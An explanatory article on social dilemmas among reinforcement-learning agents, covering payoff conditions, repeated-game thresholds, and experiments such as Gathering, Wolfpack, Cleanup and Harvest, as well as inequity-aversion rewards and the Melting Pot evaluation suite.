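# Social dilemmas and coalitions among reinforcement-learning agents

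## What a social dilemma is and how learning agents enter one

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone gains if all cooperate, yet temptation or fear pushes each participant to defect. Overfishing is a standard example. Each crew earns more by catching more fish, but when every crew does so, the stock collapses and they all earn less. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) lists overfishing along with overgrazing, internet congestion and the pricing algorithms of competing firms.

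Social dilemmas can arise among programs, such as pricing algorithms, as well as among people. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. When several agents share an environment and each has its own reward, what is good for one may be bad for another, and they can all learn behavior that leaves every one of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

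### Greed and fear

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who each choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs describe it:

- R, the reward, is what each player earns when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is what each earns when both defect.
- S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player earns by cooperating with a defector.
- T, the temptation, is what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator.

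Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when these payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

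The condition on 2R ensures that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. If R were 3, S were 0 and T were 7, taking turns would earn each player an average of 3.5, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S. Both terms refer only to payoffs, not to what a player feels.

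Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most studied of these games. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the co-player defects. Defection is better by one point either way, so two players who reason like this earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium in this game, but mutual cooperation is not, because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, since both players might still gain by changing their strategies together.

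Two other games each isolate one of the motives. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. The table below compares the three games, using the payoffs from Leibo and colleagues. The last column gives the equilibria in which neither player randomises.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria |
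|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect |

A short formula shows how the motives work. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q. The advantage of defecting over cooperating is then

q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

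The sum depends more on greed when the co-player is likely to cooperate, and more on fear when the co-player is likely to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the sum is 1 whatever q is. In Chicken it is 2q − 1, so defection is the better choice only if the co-player cooperates more than half the time. In the Stag Hunt it is 1 − 2q, so defection is better only if the co-player cooperates less than half the time. Agents confident that the other will cooperate would therefore cooperate in the Stag Hunt, which resolves the dilemma, but in Chicken they would have reason to exploit the other by defecting.

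Definitions differ on whether all three games are dilemmas. Fatima and colleagues note that the psychologist Robyn Dawes originally required defection to be the better choice whatever the other player does, which excludes Chicken and the Stag Hunt. They prefer a looser definition from 1983 that includes both. The looser definition suits learning agents better because an agent can learn to defect out of fear even in a game where cooperation is also an equilibrium.

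### When the players meet again

The case for defection weakens when the game may continue. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability γ, and that both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the co-player defects and then defecting in every later round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash described this strategy when commenting on a 1950 experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a hundred rounds. Nash observed that the strategy is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

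A player who keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger co-player expects

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ).

A player who defects now collects T once and P from then on:

T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ).

Cooperation holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ turns this into R ≥ T − γ(T − P), and so

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs above, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. If γ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25. If γ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5. The threat is credible because, if each player expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone.

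Cooperation requires a higher discount factor γ when the temptation payoff T is larger. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the same example with T = 5 and gets a threshold of γ = 1/2. A milder punishment can also raise the threshold. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last action, answers a single defection with a single defection, and in Garrido-Merchán's game it sustains cooperation only when γ is at least 2/3.

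The open end matters because if the players know which round is last, nothing deters defection in that round. Nothing then deters it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

This shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every value of γ, and there are many others. By the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can get almost any achievable pair of average payoffs in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. We therefore learn very little from being told that two players "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

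Experiments with people also show that the threshold matters, though about half of the subjects defected even when cooperation could have been stable. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. By their seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects opened with cooperation when the threshold for stable cooperation was met, against 14% when it was not.

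### From one learning agent to several

Reinforcement learning replaces the reasoning player with one that adjusts its behaviour to its rewards. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses actions from what it has observed. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less:

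r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor. It shares a symbol with the continuation probability because both enter the calculation in the same way. A reward one step away counts γ times as much, whether because the game might stop before then or because the designer has made the agent less patient. Garrido-Merchán concludes that if one experiment reports defection at γ = 0.4 and another reports cooperation at γ = 0.6, in a game whose threshold is one half, the difference may come from the discount factor setting and not from the learning algorithm. Memory matters in the same way, since an agent that cannot condition on past moves cannot retaliate.

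Two families of algorithm recur in this field. Policy-gradient methods nudge the policy directly in whichever direction raises the expected return. Q-learning instead keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

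where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Often each agent sees only part of the state. A payoff table like the ones above is a Markov game with a single state. In a game with many states, cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies rather than single actions. A dilemma of this kind is called a sequential social dilemma, and the Gathering and Wolfpack games are examples.

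The reward functions determine what kind of problem the agents face. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three settings. In shared-reward games, all agents receive the same reward, and the difficulty is to coordinate and to work out whose action helped. In zero-sum games, the rewards always sum to zero, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, which include social dilemmas, each agent has its own reward, and their interests partly agree and partly conflict.

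When more than two agents play, some can form a coalition, a group that acts together and shares the gain. It then matters who joins and how the members divide the gain. One rule is to give each member its Shapley value, which is its average marginal contribution.

### Why independent learners tend to defect

The simplest way to train agents in a Markov game is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. Most of the early experiments use this method, with algorithms designed for a single agent. One such algorithm, Q-learning, provably finds the best policy for one agent in a finite environment that follows fixed rules, given suitable learning rates. That guarantee does not extend to an environment containing other learning agents, because their behaviour changes as they learn.

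Suppose an agent discovers that defecting earns 4 against a cooperative co-player. By the time it has shifted its policy towards defection, the co-player may have made the same discovery, in which case defecting earns 1 and the agent's estimate is out of date. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Garrido-Merchán states that treating the other agents as part of the environment is valid only while their policies stay fixed.

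The payoffs, not the moving target alone, explain why the agents end up defecting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, when a learner without memory lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.1, it raises its own expected payoff by 0.1 and lowers its co-player's by 0.3, whatever the co-player's current policy. The co-player's loss is not part of the agent's own reward, so it does not affect what the agent learns. Both agents have the same incentive, so both learn to cooperate less until they reach mutual defection.

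Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible, but they are still hard to find. The threat of retaliation deters an agent from defecting only if its co-player already retaliates. Early in training, the co-player typically acts roughly at random, and the best response to random play is to defect. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game "notoriously hard to converge to" by self-interested reward maximisation, and *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that pairs of selfish gradient learners converge to mutual defection.

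Independent learners tend to defect, but no theorem guarantees it, and there are counterexamples. In simulations from *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022), two Q-learners with no memory settled on defection only when the gain from cooperation was small. When the gain was large, they cooperated much of the time, even though defection was the better move in any single round. Occasionally the estimated value of cooperating dropped below that of defecting, and both agents switched. Because both were then defecting, defection earned low rewards and its estimated value fell almost at once, so they returned to cooperation. Retaliation cannot explain this, since the agents remember nothing. The non-stationarity that undermines Q-learning's guarantees favours cooperation here.

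*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) went further and proved that agents that begin by always defecting can learn to cooperate. The agents remember the previous round, and the proof requires their starting value estimates to be optimistic enough. With the payoffs used above and γ = 0.6, permanent mutual defection is worth 2.5 and permanent mutual cooperation 7.5. As the agents keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls towards 2.5. If the starting estimate for cooperating after a mutual defection is above 2.5, the estimate for defection eventually falls below it and both agents try cooperating. They then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection until the estimate for defecting after a mutual cooperation has fallen as well. From then on they cooperate. Their final policy, known as Pavlov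 or win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

The proof is limited to self-play, in which both players read from and write to a single table of estimates. Without exploration, the players always switch actions together, so neither can exploit the other. Bertrand and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that sometimes explore at random, and find similar behaviour in neural-network versions, but two agents with separate tables could still learn different strategies.

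For separate learners, the outcome depends heavily on the settings. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that a high weight on future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate all favour cooperation between two agents with a memory of one round. The number of learners and the differences between them also matter. In simulations from *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a population converged to unconditional defection when all its members learned at the same speed. When the speeds varied, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move but forgives some defections, and earned close to the best possible payoff.

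## Gathering and Wolfpack: finding the dilemma inside a video game

Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built two small video games, Gathering and Wolfpack, to study sequential social dilemmas, in which whole policies rather than single moves count as cooperation or defection. They also devised a procedure for testing whether such a game contains a dilemma.

### The games and the agents

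Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid. In Gathering, two players collect apples. An apple earns 1 point and grows back after a set number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a set number of steps. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance, called the capture radius, receives a reward, and each receives more if both are there. Leibo and colleagues justify the bonus with a story in which scavengers can steal a carcass more easily from a lone wolf than from a pair.

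Each agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value Q of every action from a picture of the agent's surroundings. The picture covers 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one for each action: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, firing the beam and standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the discount factor is normally 0.99. At first the agents act entirely at random, and the share of random actions falls to 10% during training. Each agent learns independently from a store of its own recent experience.

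### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

Cooperation in these games comes in degrees, so a definition has to begin with which policies count as cooperative. Take a set of cooperative policies and a separate set of defecting ones, and pick a policy from each, c and d. Let V(x, y) be the return that a player following x can expect, from a given starting state, when the co-player follows y. Then

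R = V(c, c), P = V(d, d), S = V(c, d), T = V(d, c).

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with the two sets of policies, where these values satisfy the four conditions for a social dilemma from at least one starting state. Because the definition includes the sets, the same game can be a dilemma with one pair of sets and not with another.

Leibo and colleagues measure the four values as follows:

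1. They choose a behaviour to count. In Gathering it is how often an agent fires while both players are in the game. In Wolfpack it is two minus the average number of wolves at a capture, which runs from 0 if the wolves always hunt together to 1 if they always hunt alone.
2. They set two thresholds. A policy below the lower one counts as cooperative and a policy above the higher one as defecting. Anything in between belongs to neither set.
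3. They train policies of both kinds by varying the environment. Plentiful apples and short removals produce Gathering agents that seldom fire, while scarce apples and long removals produce aggressive ones. In Wolfpack, a large capture radius and bonus produce pack hunters, and a small radius and bonus produce lone wolves.
4. They draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each player, play out the four possible pairings, and enter the returns in a two-by-two table. They repeat this with new draws until the averages settle. The result is the empirical payoff matrix.
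5. They test the inequalities. The signs of T − R (greed) and P − S (fear) then show which kind of dilemma it is.

Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, applied the procedure to a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid and published complete matrices. Two agents who stand on the stag's square together earn 25 each. A plant earns 2, and meeting the stag alone costs 1. In one variant the agents and the stag start from fixed squares and the stag then wanders at random. The average payoffs there, with the row player's first, were:

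| | Co-player hunts | Co-player forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts** | 15.29, 15.26 | 0.49, 1.88 |
| **Player forages** | 2.02, 0.24 | 1.98, 1.99 |

For the row player, R is 15.29, P is 1.98, S is 0.49 and T is 2.02. Mutual hunting is far better than any other outcome, so the first three conditions hold. Greed is negative (2.02 − 15.29 = −13.27) and fear is positive (1.98 − 0.49 = 1.49), so this is a Stag Hunt. By the formula for the advantage of defecting, foraging is the better choice only if the co-player hunts less than about a tenth of the time.

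### What the agents learned

After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired more often where apples were scarce and where a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues call the length of the removal the "cost of conflict". The victim bears this cost, while the attacker gets more time alone with the apples. The differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases. Where apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents gained nothing by removing a rival and did not learn to do it.

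In Wolfpack, a larger bonus and a larger capture radius both led to more joint captures. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other.

Most of the Gathering settings that passed the test were Prisoner's Dilemmas. There is greed because an agent that removes a peaceful rival can take all the apples. There is fear because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents each get some, since they tend to take turns removing each other. Wolfpack produced all three types of dilemma, depending on the radius and the bonus. Some parameter settings produced no dilemma.

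Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents and left the games as they were:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More | More |
| Larger store of experience | Less | Less |

Network size has opposite effects in two games that can have the same type of payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the other player, but hitting a moving rival with a beam takes aim and timing, so a larger network makes defection easier to learn. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder to learn, because a lone wolf only has to reach the prey, while a pack hunter must also keep track of its partner. A model that contains only the four payoffs cannot reproduce this difference.

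The evidence for the effect is fairly thin. The experiment compared two network sizes, and the explanation came afterwards, without a separate measurement of how hard each skill was. DeepMind's own summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, adds that the more capable agents fired more at every level of scarcity. There seems to be no direct replication.

The general idea that a behaviour's difficulty matters as well as its payoff has better support. In the Stag Hunt variant above, hunting is the better choice against almost any co-player, yet the independent learners that Yasir and colleagues trained settled on foraging. Training for twelve times as long and searching for better settings did not help. Agents did learn to hunt if they first practised in a version where plants were worth nothing, and they kept earning far more than foragers after the plants regained their value. A single learner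 that controlled both players and maximised their combined reward also did poorly without such practice. It faced no risk from another agent's choices, so the obstacle was probably the difficulty of catching a wandering stag rather than a conflict of interest.

Coordinated hunting is sometimes easier to learn. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, trained independent predators to chase a prey that accelerated faster than they did. A lone predator rarely caught it. When two predators hunted and only the one that made the catch was rewarded, both ran after the prey. When both were rewarded for any catch, one chased and the other blocked the escape route. The correlation between where a predator spent its time and where the prey did was then 0.65 for the chaser and 0.01 for the blocker. This fits the finding that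 group rewards produce joint hunting in Wolfpack. But a predator that shares every catch cannot gain by hunting alone, so the experiment tests coordination more than it tests a dilemma.

Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the threat of retaliation deters patient players from defecting. In Gathering, a defecting agent spends time aiming and firing now and collects the extra apples later, so an impatient agent has less reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues give no such account for Wolfpack. Retaliation could do little to deter defection in either game, since the network receives only the current picture and has no record of earlier actions. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) note that in their own games, too, agents that play from the screen image cannot maintain cooperation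 without memory.

A larger store of experience reduced defection in both games. According to Leibo and colleagues, extra experience of the rival in Gathering helps an agent more with dodging than with aiming. In Wolfpack, extra experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

### How much depends on the experimenter's choices

The payoff matrix depends on where the cooperative policies come from. The definition separates cooperative from defecting policies by thresholds on behaviour, but in the experiments Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by training environment, which may distort the payoffs. An agent that trained among plentiful apples rarely came under fire and may never have learned to dodge. If it then does badly against an aggressive agent where apples are scarce, part of its loss comes from lack of skill. That would lower S and make fear look stronger than it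 would be for a peaceful agent that could dodge.

One check is to produce the cooperative policies in another way. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, rebuilt Gathering and trained both cooperators and defectors in the same environment. The defectors maximised their own reward, while the cooperators also gave half weight to the other player's reward. The researchers then mixed the two policies in eleven proportions, from full defection to full cooperation. An agent earned more by becoming less cooperative while its co-player stayed the same, but the two earned more in total when both became more cooperative. The Prisoner's Dilemma in Gathering therefore does not depend on training the cooperators where apples are plentiful.

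Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid thresholds. They define cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of the two players' returns, and they call a game a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium. This makes the choice of policies less arbitrary, but it also changes which games count as social dilemmas. The Stag Hunt no longer qualifies, because when both players hunt the stag, neither has a reason to switch.

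Another worry is that the matrix pairs policies that were not trained together. Agents that learn together can adapt so closely to each other that they perform badly with anyone else, and a low payoff would then reflect unfamiliarity more than exploitation. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares partners from the same training run with partners from separate runs. In a game called Laser Tag, switching to an unfamiliar partner cut the average return by 34% to 72%, depending on the map. In Gathering the return fell only from 147.34 to 146.89, presumably because the game requires little coordination. This suggests that unfamiliarity has little effect on the Gathering matrices. It is more likely to affect the Wolfpack matrices, because pack hunting requires coordination.

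Even if its payoffs are accurate, a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix compares only one set of aggressive policies with one set of peaceful ones. The aggressive set does better against either kind of co-player, but mutual aggression may not be an equilibrium of the whole game, because the matrix leaves out every other policy. An agent that fires only after being hit, or one that is very good at dodging, might do better than both sets.

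Researchers also use the name "Gathering" for different games. Wang and colleagues let apples grow back after 40 steps and remove a player for 20. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write the players' policies as programs, both numbers are 25. Leibo and colleagues found that these two numbers affect how aggressive agents become and whether the game is a dilemma, so results from one version may not hold in another. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) has a language model write a single program that controls all four players, and points out that this turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. The program has one goal for the whole group, so no player has an interest of its own.

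### How selfish the agents can be

The inequalities show whether a game is a social dilemma, but not how severe it is. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose a measure of severity in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Suppose each player keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s*, is the largest share that players can keep for cooperating to be the better choice whatever the others do. A level near 1 means that a little sharing is enough. With n players, the level cannot fall below 1/n, where everyone in effect receives an equal part of the group's total.

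For two players the calculation is short. If defecting gains a player g and costs the co-player l, the defector keeps sg of the gain and loses (1 − s)l in shared reward. The two are equal when

s* = l/(g + l).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the co-player's by 3, so the level is 3/4. In Chicken, the temptation to defect arises against a cooperator, where defecting raises the player's payoff by 1 and lowers the co-player's by 2, so the level is 2/3. The level is also 2/3 in the Stag Hunt, but the temptation arises against a defector.

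Adding players usually makes a dilemma harder to resolve. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives up 1 point so that the other two can split 3, players can keep only 3/5 of their own reward if the dilemma is to be resolved. If all 3 points go to a single neighbour instead, they can still keep 3/4, provided that each player shares the rest only with the player whose cooperation it depends on.

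Willis and colleagues also use a stricter definition of a social dilemma, in which cooperating must raise the group's total whatever the others do. The grid-world Stag Hunt above does not meet it, because switching from foraging to hunting while the other player forages lowers the pair's total from 3.97 to 2.37.

A video game has no payoff table from which to read g and l, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents. They started with agents that kept all their own reward, lowered the share kept, s, in steps, and looked for the largest s at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best they had measured. In Commons Harvest, where seven agents can pick apple patches so bare that nothing grows back, the total averaged 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29, so the level lies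 between those two shares. At s = 0.29, an agent keeps 29% of its reward and each of the six others receives about 12%. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if agents keep a river clean, the level was between 0.25 and 0.29.

These figures depend on the learners as well as on the game. Willis and colleagues started from selfish agents to make sure that sharing could move a group out of a bad equilibrium. Agents that had first trained alone learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the estimated level, though more slowly. The standard for full cooperation is also only the best result that training found. In Commons Harvest, for example, one agent alone collected more than seven cooperating agents did together.

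A third game, Externality Mushrooms, is not a social dilemma, although its rules suggest one. A red mushroom rewards only the agent that eats it, while a green one rewards everyone, and selfish agents that trained together from the start ate almost nothing but red. Sharing rewards did not raise the group's total. Willis and colleagues then mixed cooperative and defecting policies in every proportion and plotted the payoffs in a Schelling diagram, which showed that agents were generally better off cooperating. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent benefits in the long run from eating green ones. The selfish agents had not learned this, so poor results among selfish learners are not enough to show that a game is a social dilemma.

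## Cleanup, Melting Pot and SocialJax: testing groups and their behaviour with strangers

Gathering and Wolfpack have two players each, but dilemmas such as overfishing involve many. Much of the research on larger groups uses two other games, Cleanup and Harvest. Later collections of test games include versions of both, sometimes called Clean Up and Commons Harvest.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Cleanup is a public-goods game, in which players can make a personal sacrifice to provide something that everyone shares. In the version from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), five agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect in a field. Waste builds up in a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as the waste increases, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level,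 so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples.

Harvest is a commons game, in which players are tempted to take too much from a shared resource. The resource is apples, which grow back faster when other apples are nearby. At each step, a bare spot with three or more apples nearby has a 5% chance of growing a new one, an average wait of 20 steps. With one apple nearby, the chance is 0.5% and the average wait is 200 steps. With none, nothing grows back for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1 point but destroys the patch for everyone.

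In both games an agent can also fine another with a beam. A fine costs the sender 1 point and the target 50.

### Schelling diagrams

A payoff matrix becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so researchers use a Schelling diagram instead. Its two lines show what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting as more of the other players cooperate.

Suppose four players can each put 1 point into a pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. If k of the other three contribute, a player who defects earns 2k/4, or 0.5k. A player who contributes earns 2(k + 1)/4 − 1, or 0.5k − 0.5.

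| Co-players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player contributes** | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Player defects** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

A player earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Everyone then earns 0, whereas each of the four would have earned 1 if all had contributed.

Greed and fear appear at opposite ends of the diagram. Greed means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when most co-players cooperate (here 1.5 against 1), and fear means that it does so when few cooperate (0 against −0.5). Hughes and colleagues keep the other conditions from the two-player case, except the one about taking turns.

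Drawing the diagram for a video game requires cooperative and defecting policies, which Hughes and colleagues obtained by changing agents' abilities or rewards. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success. The resulting diagrams show that both games are social dilemmas.

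### Four measures of a group

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced four measures of how a group is doing:

- **Total return**, which they call efficiency, is the reward that all agents together collect per step.
- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- **Sustainability** is the average step at which agents collect their rewards. It is low if they strip the orchard early.
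- **Peace** is the average number of agents in play. In their game, a hit from a beam removes an agent for 25 steps, so with 12 agents and 1,000 steps, 40 hits lower peace from 12 to 11.

For N agents with returns R₁, …, R_N, equality is

E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ).

Suppose two groups of four agents have returns of (10, 10, 10, 10) and (40, 0, 0, 0), so both total 40. In the first group all the differences are zero, so E = 1. In the second, the double sum contains six differences of 40, which add up to 240, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so E = 1 − 240/320 = 0.25. This is the minimum for four agents with no negative returns. For N such agents the minimum is 1/N, so equality scores for groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

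The measures help because total return alone doesn't show how a group achieved it. Perolat and colleagues trained independent learners in an early version of Harvest. At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. As they became better at finding apples, they stripped the orchard. After about 1,500 episodes they collected less than half as many apples as at the start. Then they learned to shoot one another. With fewer agents in play at any time, the apples could recover. Total return and sustainability rose slightly above their original levels, while peace kept falling. When the researchers disabled the shooting beam, sustainability stayed much lower.

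Equality depended on the map. Where walls left an area with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples. On a map without walls, learning first gave no such advantage.

### Penalties for inequality

Agents that learned only from their own apples did badly in both of Hughes and colleagues' games. The researchers therefore changed the reward, using a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike both having less than others and having more. If agent i receives reward rᵢ at some step, it learns from

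uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents j. Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade. The running total is needed because agents seldom eat apples on the same step. The number α sets the penalty for being behind, and β sets the penalty for being ahead.

The pot game shows what the penalties do, if e stands for a player's payoff. When three players contribute and one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the others earn 0.5. The defector is 1 point ahead of each of them, so a penalty of β reduces its payoff to 1.5 − β. Contributing would have earned 1 with no penalty, so any β above 0.5 removes the greed. A lone contributor earns −0.5 while the others earn 0.5, and the penalty of α for being behind increases the fear of contributing alone. With a large enough β, the Prisoner's Dilemma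 becomes a Stag Hunt.

In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead worked. When all five agents had it, two cleaned consistently and the total return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that grows apples for the others. The penalty for being behind did not help, because an agent can reduce it by fining a rival, which does not clean the river.

In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped only a little, while the penalty for being behind helped a lot, even when just one of the five agents had it. That agent fined those who got ahead, and they learned to pick fewer apples. The orchard survived, but the fines took away a large part of the reward the group earned from apples.

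One objection is that this method removes the dilemma instead of solving it. Hughes and colleagues describe it as changing the "effective payoff structure", and in the pot game a large enough β eliminates the temptation to exploit cooperators. The method may still be useful to a designer who trains every agent in a system, but it is much less useful where agents have different owners, because each owner would gain by leaving the penalty out. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with only the penalty for being ahead are easy to exploit, and that most of the group must have this penalty for cooperation to emerge.

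The benefit depends on the timing of the penalties as well as on the changed payoffs. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. In both games, a selfish act brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, so agents have difficulty learning from the damage. An immediate penalty avoids this delay.

### When the agents are unequal

Comparing rewards can backfire if some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison and one prisoner gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction:

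| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If both cooperate, the second prisoner is 5 points behind and receives a penalty of 5α. Defecting would gain it 1 point and narrow the gap to 2, which cuts the penalty to 2α. The penalty was meant to encourage cooperation, but it raises the incentive to defect from 1 to 1 + 3α.

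Demir and colleagues compare agents by each one's position within its own range of payoffs. When both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, each is two thirds of the way from its worst outcome to its best, so neither is penalised. In a video game the true range is unknown, so they use the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. This is only a rough substitute, since an agent that has always done badly has a narrow range.

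They tested the change in a version of Harvest where five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under the original formula, the low earners received penalties so heavy that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With the corrected formula, both groups collected apples and shot each other less. The corrected formula also multiplies each agent's penalties by a weight, so that agents with more influence on the game can face larger penalties. The designer has to choose these weights by hand for each game.

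### Melting Pot: playing with strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests that measure how agents perform with co-players they did not train with. Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate, which is the game with its map and rules, and a background population of bots. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train on the substrate as much as their designers like, but they first meet the bots during the test and do not learn while it runs.

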